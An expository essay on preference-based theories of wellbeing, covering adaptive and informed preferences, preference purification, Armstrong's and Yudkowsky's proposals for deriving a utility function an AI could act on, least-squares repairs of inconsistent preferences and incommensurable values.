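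Benevolent preferences can distort the total too. Suppose a boy gets a present that his mother and grandmother wanted him to have. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), would count any pleasure they take in it, but not their further concern for the boy, because his gain is already in the total. Harsanyi went further and excluded all external preferences from the social total. This is awkward for him because his case against hedonism relied on parents' concern for their children, which his total leaves out.

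In a 1986 essay, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued for filtering the preferences that go into a social decision, which he called "laundering" them, and not just using rights to block bad results. He looked for reasons for filtering that people would accept themselves. People have preferences about their own preferences, and a man who is ashamed of his prejudice may not want the government to act on it. But some bigots are proud of their prejudice, and excluding their preferences requires a further principle, such as that everyone deserves respect.

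Appealing to respect for persons may create more problems for preference utilitarians than it solves. Liberty Fund's *A Critique of Preferentism* asks why, if we respect preferences because of the people who form them, we should add them up and let the total override one person. Respect could instead be what Nozick called a side constraint, a limit on how anyone may treat a person that holds even when breaking it would prevent more disrespect elsewhere. So a principle that explains why a proud bigot's preference shouldn't count may also be a reason not to maximise preference satisfaction.

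### Wanting only what one can get

Jon Elster's essay "Sour grapes", in Sen and Williams's collection, discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Since the fox no longer wants the grapes, a utilitarian who goes by his preferences sees no loss in keeping them from him. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of desire is a poor justification for withholding them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive.

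Sen and Williams make a related point about a person who lacks the courage to want freedom under a severely oppressive regime. In later work, Sen described beggars, exhausted labourers and dominated housewives who learn to be content with very little, so their deprivation looks mild when measured by unsatisfied desire. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), wrote about malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They did not see this as something to protest about until they learned of other possibilities through a government programme.

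Information changed these women's view of their situation, so Harsanyi's theory can handle their case. The theory is less helpful with the fox, who may already know what grapes taste like. Elster therefore distinguishes adaptation from learning. A farm labourer who moves to a city may come to prefer it because he has learned what city life is like, and if so he should still prefer it after moving back to the farm. If he has only got used to the city, his preference will tend to reverse when he moves back, and we can't tell from either preference where he would be better off.

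Elster does not object to people who reduce their desires on purpose. Someone who realises he can't have all he wants and deliberately learns to value what is available, as the Stoics recommended, has shaped his own preferences, whereas adaptive preferences form without a person noticing. Because both processes can produce the same desires, Elster suggests a test based on what happens when a person's options change. Gaining or losing an option should not reverse a strict preference between two things. Suppose a free man would rather be a free civilian than a concentration camp prisoner, and rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, his order of preference becomes guard, free civilian, prisoner. He fails the test because he now ranks being a guard above the other two, although only his options have changed. He would have passed if he had only become indifferent between freedom and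 prison, while still ranking both above being a guard.

In his main argument against utilitarianism, Elster supposes that the Industrial Revolution gave people more but also made them want more, and left them more frustrated than before. The following numbers are invented to fit his assumptions.

| | Pre-industrial life | Early industrial life | Richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility with pre-industrial wants | 10 | 8 | 7 |
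| Total utility with industrial wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Before industrialisation, people prefer the life they have. Afterwards, they prefer industrial life and want more of it. Utilitarians who use only the order of people's preferences can't say whether the change was good, because the answer depends on whether they use the earlier or the later preferences. Utilitarians who can compare total satisfaction must conclude that industrialisation made things worse, because satisfaction fell from 10 to 6. Elster found this unacceptable. He thought people had gained autonomy, because their wants no longer just followed their circumstances, and that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. If satisfaction always came first, a government could solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers.

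Elster admitted a gap in the argument. The frustration might have come from unrealistic hopes rather than higher wants, in which case utilitarians could reasonably discount it. He cited a classic study of American soldiers, which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. One explanation is that frequent promotions gave the soldiers excessive hopes. Elster suspected that industrialisation would also have frustrated people with realistic hopes, but he wasn't sure.

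A preference utilitarian could respond by counting only preferences that people form under decent conditions, with real alternatives. Elster's essay gives this idea some support, since he argues that if someone wants to do something and knows she is free not to, necessity can't be what made her want it. But some missing alternatives matter more than others. We can probably trust a woman's preference for nursing even if she could never have joined the navy, but not her preference for a marriage she could never have refused. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health and practical reason, could explain the difference, but it consists of things people should be able to have whether or not they ask for them. Greaves and Lederman hold that preferencists can't use prior claims about what is objectively good for people when they idealise preferences, because those claims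 would then mostly or entirely determine what counts as good for people.

Observers can also easily mistake a constrained choice for an adapted preference. A woman may stay with a harsh employer because her children would otherwise go hungry. She would choose differently if she had better options, but that does not mean she is wrong to prefer staying, given the options she has.

### Consulting a better-informed self

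Preferencists idealise preferences to deal with mistakes like Ron's about his medicine, but the idealised preferences may be no better a guide to what is good for someone. Harsanyi pointed out that an addict whose craving passed Brandt's test could still sensibly try to get rid of it with medication, hypnosis or behaviour therapy.

Full information can also give people preferences that don't suit them as they are. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, by Heathwood, discusses an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who said he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but getting some now would do him no good because he hadn't trained his palate. Harsanyi thought the problem disappeared once we described the informed preference properly, as a preference for eating caviar with a trained palate. Peter Railton's more general answer is that what is good for a person is what his informed self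 would want for his actual, uninformed self. But the informed self may not want what is good for the uninformed one. Heathwood imagines an informed self who would want someone to shoot him if he were ever that ignorant. We could stipulate that the informed self wants only what is good for the person, but then we would be defining a person's good in terms of itself.

The philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned whether there is any single informed self to consult. Some lives depend on ignorance of others. In Sobel's example, someone who vividly knows modern city life can't also know at first hand what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never experienced it. An adviser could live each life in turn, but his memories of one would affect his experience of the next. He could forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but it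 isn't obvious that someone with so many conflicting memories would judge well. Rosati argued that what a person takes from such experiences depends on her character, which the experiences would also change. So one person could become fully informed in several ways and end up with different preferences, and her actual preferences might not determine which to follow.

Harsanyi asked only for relevant information. Ron needs to know what each medicine does to pneumonia, which he can learn without having lived as a farmer. But when Peter chooses between mathematics and history, the relevant information includes what each life would be like, so the difficulties Sobel and Rosati raised still apply to some of the most important choices people make.

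Heathwood suggests that we may not need to idealise preferences. In his example, he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating it would be good for him in itself, because he would get something he wants, but bad for him overall, because it would frustrate many of his later desires, such as not to feel sick and to go on a hike. His actual desires are therefore enough to show that he shouldn't eat the pie.

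We can handle Ron's case in a similar way if we count only what people want for its own sake. He wants medicine B only as a means to getting well, so medicine A gives him more of what counts. Heathwood notes that even this restriction has a drawback. A father may want to see top marks on his son's report card only because of what they could lead to, but getting his wish still seems good for him.

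In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), Heathwood applies the same strategy to irrational, base, pointless and artificially aroused desires. He argues that each either is not really defective or is defective in a way that a theory of actual desires can allow for. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), he distinguishes merely being disposed to try to get something from finding it genuinely attractive, and he thinks that only genuine attraction bears on a person's wellbeing. This could explain why washing his hands does the compulsive hand-washer no good, without appeal to what he would want if he were calmer. It might also help with the soldier, who can act out of duty without finding anything attractive in his own death. But choices then become weaker evidence of what is good for people, since a choice may show only what someone was disposed to do.

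These defences don't solve the problem of the sadist. Parfit imagines someone who knows all the alternatives and would most prefer a life in which he causes as much pain as he can without being caught. A desire theorist can accept that such a life would be good for this man and still condemn it, because a theory of wellbeing does not determine what is right. A preference utilitarian, however, has to add the man's satisfaction to the total or find a reason to leave it out.

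### Pleasure and objective goods

Singer explained his move to hedonism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which he wrote with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. Like Hare, he had once thought that moral judgements could not be objectively true. If there are no facts about what is worth wanting, it is natural to give weight to whatever people do want. Parfit's later work helped change Singer's mind. In one of Parfit's examples, a man cares about his future normally, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will feel just as bad when it comes. He has made no factual mistake, and his preferences need not conflict with one another, but they seem irrational. If they are, some reasons to want or avoid things don't come from people's preferences.

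De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued, following the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, that only pleasure is good in itself. They understood pleasure broadly, as consciousness that a person finds desirable while having it. The example of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays does not establish this, because someone who thinks that knowledge and friendship are also good in themselves can agree that he is irrational.

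Ng reached hedonism by extending Harsanyi's reasoning. He argues that, besides mistaken and spurious preferences, we should discount irrational tendencies, whether inborn or acquired, such as caring too little about our future welfare or pursuing biological fitness at the expense of our happiness. Once we remove these and stop double counting concern for others, he thinks we should maximise happiness. But Harsanyi could reply that a mother who knowingly gives up some happiness for her children has made no mistake by her own standards. Ng's argument works only if we already accept happiness as the standard for judging her preferences.

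Hedonists also have to say what pleasure is. Parfit denied that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy share any distinctive feeling. He thought they were alike in that people want these experiences while having them. Heathwood uses this idea to defend desire theories. If pleasure is experience that a person wants, desire theorists can explain why it is good for her. If it is just a certain kind of feeling, she might not care about it, and then it is unclear why it would be good for her.

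Another objection is that we sometimes get exactly what we wanted and are disappointed. This seems to show that getting what we want isn't what makes us better off, though Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A defence of the desire theory of well-being*, argues that desire theorists can answer the objection. Hedonists have trouble with some of the same cases as preferencists. A sadist can enjoy his cruelty, and Elster points out that a measure of pleasure may not distinguish a resigned person's contentment from that of someone who has what she freely wants.

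Parfit's examples of goods that might be on an objective list include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include deception and the loss of liberty or dignity. If everyone who knew the facts wanted these goods, objective-list theorists could agree with the Success Theory about what is good for every actual person, but they would still disagree about why. On the Success Theory, deception is bad for someone because she doesn't want it, whereas objective-list theorists say that people want to avoid it because it is bad for them.

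Unusual preferences help to distinguish between these explanations. Parfit supposes that Rawls's grass-counter knows he could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics, but still prefers to count grass. If counting would not be best for him, then what a well-informed person most wants can differ from what is best for him. Preferencists might reply that no real person would have such a preference. Parfit thought this reply was inadequate, because admitting that the theory would be wrong about an imaginary person already means abandoning it.

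Heathwood replies that friendship and knowledge may seem good for everybody just because nearly everyone wants them. As with Harsanyi's solitary creatures, it is at least as plausible that friendship and knowledge would not benefit a person who had no interest in them as that they would. This fits Railton's view that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Objective-list theorists can say that the uninterested person is missing something, but it is hard to believe that things that will never interest her would do her much good.

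Parfit ended by suggesting that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have seen only half of the truth. Perhaps what is good for someone is to have things like knowledge or love and also to want them. On this combined view, the grass-counter gets little from counting because counting isn't worth much, and a bored scholar gets little from her learning because she doesn't care about it. The view would still leave open Harsanyi's question to Scanlon about how to decide whether one person's assortment of goods is more valuable than another's, and what part their own attitudes should play. For a single person, a preferencist can ask which assortment she would prefer, as long as her preferences are consistent enough to determine an answer.

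## The view that inconsistent values can be repaired into one utility function

People's preferences often depend on things that seem irrelevant. In a cafeteria, Joe takes the cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is. Each time he would pay a little extra for his choice, yet he doesn't think being at the front makes the food any better. No single utility function for cake and fruit fits both choices.

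Some economists and AI researchers think they can repair preferences like Joe's. They might claim that errors hide his consistent preferences and that an observer could recover them. That is a claim about Joe, and it could be wrong. Or they might claim only that an observer can build a consistent utility function from his conflicting preferences, even if he never had one. They would then have to defend their method of building it.

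### Removing the errors

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes how behavioural economists try to recover consistent preferences. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and measure the person's welfare by the result. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends the method, calls it preference purification.

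The cafeteria example comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argued that governments and firms should "nudge" people towards better choices, for instance by displaying healthy food prominently. They wanted people to be better off by their own judgement. They considered a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This resembles Harsanyi's test for informed preferences, but Sunstein and Thaler also need the corrected preferences to be independent of framing. If Joe's corrected preference still depended on where the cake was displayed, the cafeteria's director couldn't use it to decide where to put the cake.

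Purification is plausible in some cases, and Infante and colleagues accept one in which energy companies sell an identical product at different prices. Customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff, and it is reasonable to assume that they would rather pay less. But the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and there is no similar way to rank cake and fruit.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed a statistical version of purification in 2001. For example, a physician may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments. The answers don't fit expected utility theory, so the physician estimates a model that allows for common distortions, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains. If the estimates show that the patient counted losses double, the physician resets that weight to one, similarly corrects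 how the patient weighted probabilities, and chooses using the corrected function. This produces a single utility function, but it is the patient's own only if the extra weight on losses was a mistake. A patient who especially dreads losing the health she still has might not consider it a mistake.

### Keeping the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid guessing at hidden preferences by defining welfare in terms of choice. They describe each choice by the options available and by its "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect what a person picks but that a planner considers irrelevant. Examples are the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and which option is the default.

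Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If Joe sometimes takes cake and sometimes fruit, but never takes a stale sandwich when he could have either, then cake and fruit both rank above the sandwich. Neither ranks above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel advise the planner to accept this ambiguity.

These rankings can't form a circle. If cake ranked above fruit, fruit above the sandwich and the sandwich above cake, Joe could not choose anything from a counter with all three, because each would rule out another. Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something from a finite set, so this can't happen. But the rankings need not be transitive. Cake could rank above fruit and fruit above the sandwich while cake and the sandwich remain unranked, because in some odd circumstances Joe takes the sandwich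 over the cake. A utility function can't reproduce this pattern exactly, since it would have to rank cake above the sandwich too.

A planner can rank more options by first dropping suspect choices. As Infante and colleagues explain, Bernheim and Rangel call a choice suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what he had decided to do. If Joe took the fruit only on days when a pillar hid the cake, the planner could ignore his choices on those days and rank the cake higher.

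It is often less clear which choices to drop. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who picks one of two options in advance and the other when the moment comes. One could discard the later choice because temptation may have distorted it, or the earlier one because people may fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. They say that choice patterns alone can't settle which choice to discard. A planner who keeps both can't rank the two options, and one who drops either needs a reason beyond the choice patterns.

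### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes each person contains an "inner rational agent" with perfect reasoning and consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists who use the model explain people's mistakes psychologically, but they don't explain how a human mind would come to have the consistent preferences. The theory that people have a fast, automatic system of thought and a slow, reflective one doesn't clearly supply that explanation. The slow system evolved later, perhaps mainly to help the fast one with difficult cases, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

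To test the model, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what the fruit would do for his health. He may still find that these considerations don't settle which is better overall. If he then feels Joe's inclination to take whatever is at the front, he makes no error of reasoning by following it. So even without mistakes, his choice may still depend on how the counter is arranged. Requiring a rational agent to rank every pair of options would force SuperReasoner to make up a preference, and the director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

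The statistician Leonard Savage once repaired his own preferences. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences violate expected utility theory. Savage rewrote the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that, in each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. If he ignored those tickets, both choices were between $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

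Infante and colleagues point out that Savage's new question only gave him a third preference, which he happened to trust more than the other two. He could also have become consistent by keeping his second preference and reversing the first. He reached preferences he was willing to accept by reflecting, but that is weak evidence that he had held them all along.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification without assuming that people have an inner rational agent. He appeals to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be the ones a person ought to have, even if nothing in her mind corresponds to them yet.

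Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, also finds it more plausible to see purified preferences as those a person should have, but she argues that the project still fails for people whose attitudes are vague or unsettled. In one of her examples, someone choosing between a small flat with a short commute and a large one close to nature may never have settled how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth. Even if rationality requires them to settle this, it doesn't determine how, and until they do, they don't truly prefer either flat. An economist who settles it for them is likely to draw on the economist's own values. Thoma suspects that this happens when advocates of nudging assume that people really prefer the healthier food.

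Thoma's argument counts against the general claim that everyone has one true utility function beneath their errors. It does not apply to customers who pay too much for energy, since they already care about the price and have failed to find the lowest one, or to Bernheim and Rangel, who accept that some options will stay unranked. Infante and colleagues would allow economists to "regularise" preferences, which means adjusting inconsistent data to fit a model without claiming that the result was in the person's mind. The physician could use the corrected function in the same way, as a workable basis for a decision that someone has to make.

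### Building a function from partial preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a research agenda for building a person's utility function so that an AI system could act on it. He and Sören Mindermann had shown that no one can infer people's preferences from their behaviour without making assumptions about how rational they are, so Armstrong started with people's mental models.

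Armstrong builds the utility function from what he calls partial preferences. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, he describes someone who is going to see a film and would like a friend to come. Her mental model includes the film, herself and the friend's presence or absence, but almost nothing else about the world, so it doesn't determine what she would want in other circumstances. Armstrong looks for preferences in mental models because people who lie about what they want generally know they are lying, so their models differ from what they say. He admits that he has chosen to assume that preferences are found in these models.

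People have only a few such models in mind at any moment. To get more, Armstrong would include the judgements people would make if asked brief hypothetical questions. He wants the questions to be brief because a long conversation can create new preferences. He weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it. He would give less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as a world in which plants are conscious, because people's ordinary concepts may break down there.

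Machine learning would then group similar partial preferences and extend them to situations the person hasn't considered. A fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. Armstrong thinks gaps in people's preferences are a harder problem than contradictions. If an elected leader starts to behave like a dictator, people may not know whether to resist him as a tyrant or tolerate him as part of normal democratic politics. They don't yet have a preference because they have never thought about such a case.

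Armstrong would resolve contradictions by putting the preferences on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. If Nora's wish to visit her sister abroad has a weight of 4 and her fear of flying has a weight of 6, the total is against the trip. Armstrong makes an exception for preferences about what kind of person to be, which he considers more fragile. For these he would use a rule closer to comparing the lowest scores, so that no part of a person's identity is nearly lost. If one life scores 9 for honesty and 1 for courage, and another scores 4 for each, the first has the higher total, but comparing the lowest scores favours the second.

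Preferences about one's own preferences, or meta-preferences, can change the weights. If Nora wishes she weren't afraid of flying, and this wish is strong enough to halve the weight of her fear, the trip wins by 4 to 3. Meta-preferences don't win automatically, however. A vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person. People may also have preferences about the procedure itself, such as wanting it to favour simple principles, and Armstrong would let these change the rest of the procedure. He would combine these preferences using the default rules, so that the procedure still reaches an answer when they conflict. Preferences that refer to themselves remain an unsolved problem.

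Armstrong wants to build a utility function because he expects it to be stable. He does not think that people already have one. Inconsistent agents can lose things they value and get nothing in return, as in "money pump" arguments, and this puts pressure on them to become consistent. He expects the pressure to grow as people become better able to modify their own minds. He would therefore rather build an adequate utility function deliberately than let people's preferences drift until they happen to become stable. This argument depends on inconsistency really being harmful. A stable utility function would also preserve any mistakes made in building it.

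Armstrong acknowledges that his procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering one. Different weights and rules would produce different functions, and he hopes that any reasonable choice would give an acceptable result. He is optimistic partly because the total includes people's strong general preferences, such as that nobody should kill everyone, which would count heavily against a disastrous outcome. These preferences offer less guidance in everyday decisions, where two acceptable functions might lead to different career recommendations for Harsanyi's Peter. The agenda is also not a working method, because it needs a way to match the contents of someone's mental models to things in the world, and Armstrong only sketched how to find one.

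### Predicting what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed a different way to give an AI system good goals. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had grown up together for longer. It would do this for humanity as a whole, find the desires that converge, and use them to determine its utility function.

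Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Yudkowsky's proposal as a way to "discover" what goals people would want on reflection. The proposal can therefore allow for much conflict among people's present desires, as long as enough of it would disappear as they learned and matured. Armstrong instead works from the preferences people have now. He thinks a vastly improved self would be in circumstances too unusual for its preferences to count directly, but he would count a person's present wish to become more like that self.

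Armstrong also distrusts reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her preferences and meta-preferences until they all agree. He told the Future of Life Institute that this is easiest to reach for someone whose preferences are very simple, or who is indifferent to everything. Someone who cared about nothing would have no conflicts to resolve. If people with very different values all reached the same equilibrium, he would worry that the process had discarded much of what they cared about. Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, needs people's desires to converge.

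An older version of the LessWrong page lists, as one of the main problems with the proposal, that human values may not converge. According to the page, Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, because he had confused the question of what would be a nice place to live with that of how an AI should start. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky wrote that extrapolated humanity might choose to change the procedure or to write something other than an AI. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts about a single informed self also apply here. If a person could learn and mature in several ways and end up with different values, the designers would have to choose which way to extrapolate, and their choice would determine part of the answer.

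### A repair in numbers

Suppose someone says she values A over B by 5, B over C by 5, and A over C by only 4. Her ranking is transitive, but the strengths conflict, because the first two imply that she values A over C by 10. This matters if we want to use the strengths to compare gambles or add her gains to other people's.

A common way to fit numbers to conflicting answers is least squares, which makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. When she has compared every pair, each option's number is the sum of its margins over the others divided by the number of options:

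- A = (5 + 4) / 3 = 3
- B = (−5 + 5) / 3 = 0
- C = (−5 − 4) / 3 = −3

The fitted function puts A above B by 3, B above C by 3 and A above C by 6, so each of her answers differs from the fit by 2. In any utility function, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C must equal the gap from A to C. Her answers miss this by 6, and least squares spreads the 6 evenly over the three comparisons.

The leftover measures how much of her answers the fitted function can't reproduce. The squares of her answers add up to 25 + 25 + 16 = 66. The fitted gaps account for 9 + 9 + 36 = 54 of that, and the leftover accounts for the other 12, or about 18%. The leftover doesn't show which answer was wrong, or whether she made a mistake at all.

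In another of Thoma's examples, a person compares three flats on size, commute and closeness to nature, and prefers whichever flat is better on two of the three. They prefer the medium flat to the small one, the large to the medium, and the small to the large. If we give all three preferences the same strength, each flat wins once and loses once by the same amount, so least squares gives them all zero, and the leftover contains all three preferences in full. Someone who thought the flats equally good would also get all zeros, but with nothing left over. An adviser who saw only the fitted numbers couldn't tell these two people apart.

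Even when the fit isn't all zeros, the numbers depend on which answers we trust. In the first example, we could also restore consistency by discarding one answer and keeping the other two exactly:

| Repair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Discard A over B | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Discard B over C | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Discard A over C | 5 | 0 | −5 |

B becomes the best option if we discard the comparison of A with B, and the worst if we discard the comparison of B with C. If we minimised the sum of the errors without squaring them, all four repairs would tie with a total error of 6, so the rule wouldn't determine whether A or B was best.

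We could also keep every answer but weight some more heavily than others, as Armstrong does with partial preferences. If the comparison of A with B counts a tenth as much as each of the others in a weighted least-squares fit, A and B get equal utility. With any less weight, B gets the higher utility. So if she made that comparison when she was tired, an adviser who discounts it heavily enough will conclude that B is better for her, even though she said she preferred A by 5.

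## The view that human values should not be reduced to one utility function

Armstrong's procedure and a least-squares fit both produce a number for every option. Some philosophers think this is the wrong goal. One argument is that people don't rank some options against each other, so any numbers for them would be made up. Another is that even a complete ranking leaves out people's reasons, which an adviser may need to know.

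### Two careers and a small improvement

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary at the law firm would make the legal career better than the musical one, yet an extra £500 a year is unlikely to settle the matter for someone who had no preference between the two.

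The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets it out for any options A and B, where A+ is a slightly better version of A:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, because A+ would then be better than B.

R. Duncan Luce published a similar argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. We can use it to tell indifference from incomplete preferences. Someone who is indifferent between two identical tins of soup will take whichever is a penny cheaper. But if someone has no preference between law and music, and still has none after a pay rise in one of them, they were not indifferent to begin with, and their preferences are incomplete.

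Raz calls the two careers incommensurable. Chang, in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, uses the word for things that no single unit can measure, and points out that we can often rank such things anyway. There may be no unit for both a new car and a donation to Oxfam, but the donation could still be morally better. She thinks the lack of a common unit is enough to refute traditional forms of utilitarianism. Preference utilitarians can reply that their unit comes from a person's preferences among gambles. The chooser who gave the strawberry a utility of 0.6 didn't need strawberries and bananas to have anything in common. An unranked pair is more of a problem, because if the chooser couldn't rank the strawberry against any gamble with a chance of a banana between 0.4 and 0.7, the procedure would give a range instead of a number.

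### Incomparable or on a par

Raz thought that the two careers were not comparable, but that a person could have good reasons to choose either. He also thought that refusing to compare two things can be part of valuing one of them. For example, a man might be indignant if someone offered him a large sum of money to leave his wife for a month. Raz thought that people can have this kind of companionship only if they believe that its value can't be compared with that of money. He did not mean that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. A utility function can't represent the husband's attitude, because it ranks the month with his wife against every sum of money. Chang objects that, on Raz's account, incommensurability would depend on which social conventions, such as marriage, a person takes part in.

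Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo by imagining a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo. As neither is more creative and they are not equally creative, she concludes that there is a fourth relation, being "on a par". But arguments from small steps are risky, since adding one hair never seems to stop a man from being bald, yet adding enough hairs does.

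The distinction matters to Chang because she believes people can justify choosing either of two options that are on a par, but not either of two incomparable options. Rabinowicz has suggested that two things are on a par when a rational person may prefer either one. If he is right, parity is compatible with complete preferences. Law and music may be on a par even though one student definitely prefers law and another music. A preferencist will say that law is better for the first student and music for the second. Raz's example is therefore a problem for preferencists only if the person choosing has no preference.

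### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps one career is better and we just don't know which. Ignorance would also explain why the pay rise doesn't settle the choice. If two sealed boxes contain unknown amounts of money, one may well contain more, but we still won't know which after adding a pound to one of them.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard. This suggests that he isn't just missing facts about the consequences. He might still not know how much each consequence matters, and a few philosophers hold that all hard choices come from this kind of ignorance. Preferencists can't easily agree, because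 on their view what is better for the student depends on his preferences. They would have to say that he has a preference he doesn't know about, or would have one if he were better informed.

Broome thinks that these cases are vague. Just as a man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that law is a better career than music. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, based on a "collapsing principle". It implies that if it is false that music is better than law, but not false that law is better than music, then law is better. He compares this to a pair of scales, where the slightest tilt shows which object is heavier. Chang replies that the principle is plausible for things like weight, which we can measure in units, but not for values that have no unit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,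 philosophers have also found many counterexamples to the principle.

Vagueness could still explain Raz's example if Broome's principle is false. We could make "better career" more precise in several acceptable ways, some of which rank law above music and others music above law. Each would give a complete ranking, and the vagueness would consist in the differences between these rankings.

### Requiring every utility function to agree

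Economists have a formal model with this structure. According to *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021), Robert Aumann gave the first systematic treatment of expected utility without completeness in 1962. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) showed that a set of utility functions can represent a person's preferences among gambles if those preferences satisfy the standard axioms other than completeness. Their proof requires a technical condition on the prizes that any finite list of prizes meets. The person finds gamble x at least as good as gamble y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high an expected utility as y. She prefers x if at least one of the functions also gives x a higher expected utility than y.

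Suppose two utility functions represent a student's preferences about careers, with the first giving more weight to security and the second to music.

| Option | First function | Second function | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Law with a pay rise | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Both functions rank law with a pay rise above law without one, so she prefers it. They rank law and the clarinet differently, so she has no preference between those two, with or without the pay rise. This is the pattern in Raz's example. A large enough improvement would give her a preference. If the firm offered her a legal career that scored 10 and 7, both functions would rank it above the clarinet.

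The averages give a complete ranking, with the clarinet above law and below law with a pay rise, but she has neither of those preferences. The averages also depend on the scale of each function, so multiplying the first by ten would put law above the clarinet. The unanimity rule gives the same results on any scale.

Unanimity can also settle choices between gambles when the student can't rank the prizes. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagined a choice like this one. Suppose a better orchestra would raise the clarinet's scores to 5 and 7, and the student must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives her law with the pay rise on heads and the clarinet with the better orchestra on tails. The second gives her the ordinary clarinet career on heads and the ordinary legal career on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between the two prizes. But the first gamble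 has a higher expected utility on both functions, at 6 and 5.5 against 5 and 4.5. Hare also thought she should take it, since she is sure to get an improved version of one career or the other.

Someone still has to choose which functions belong in the model's set, and that choice determines exactly how large an improvement must be before she prefers law. Her actual attitudes may not have such a sharp boundary. The model also doesn't determine what she should do when the functions rank the options differently. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an addition by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok in which people stay with the status quo when they can't compare the options. This may explain why someone keeps her current job, but it doesn't help a student who has yet to start either career.

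### Reasons behind a ranking

Suppose two people would both rather live in a village than a city, one because it is quiet and the other because her mother lives there. If the mother moves to the city, only the second person has a reason to change her mind. Their rankings of village and city were the same, so we couldn't have predicted this from the rankings alone.

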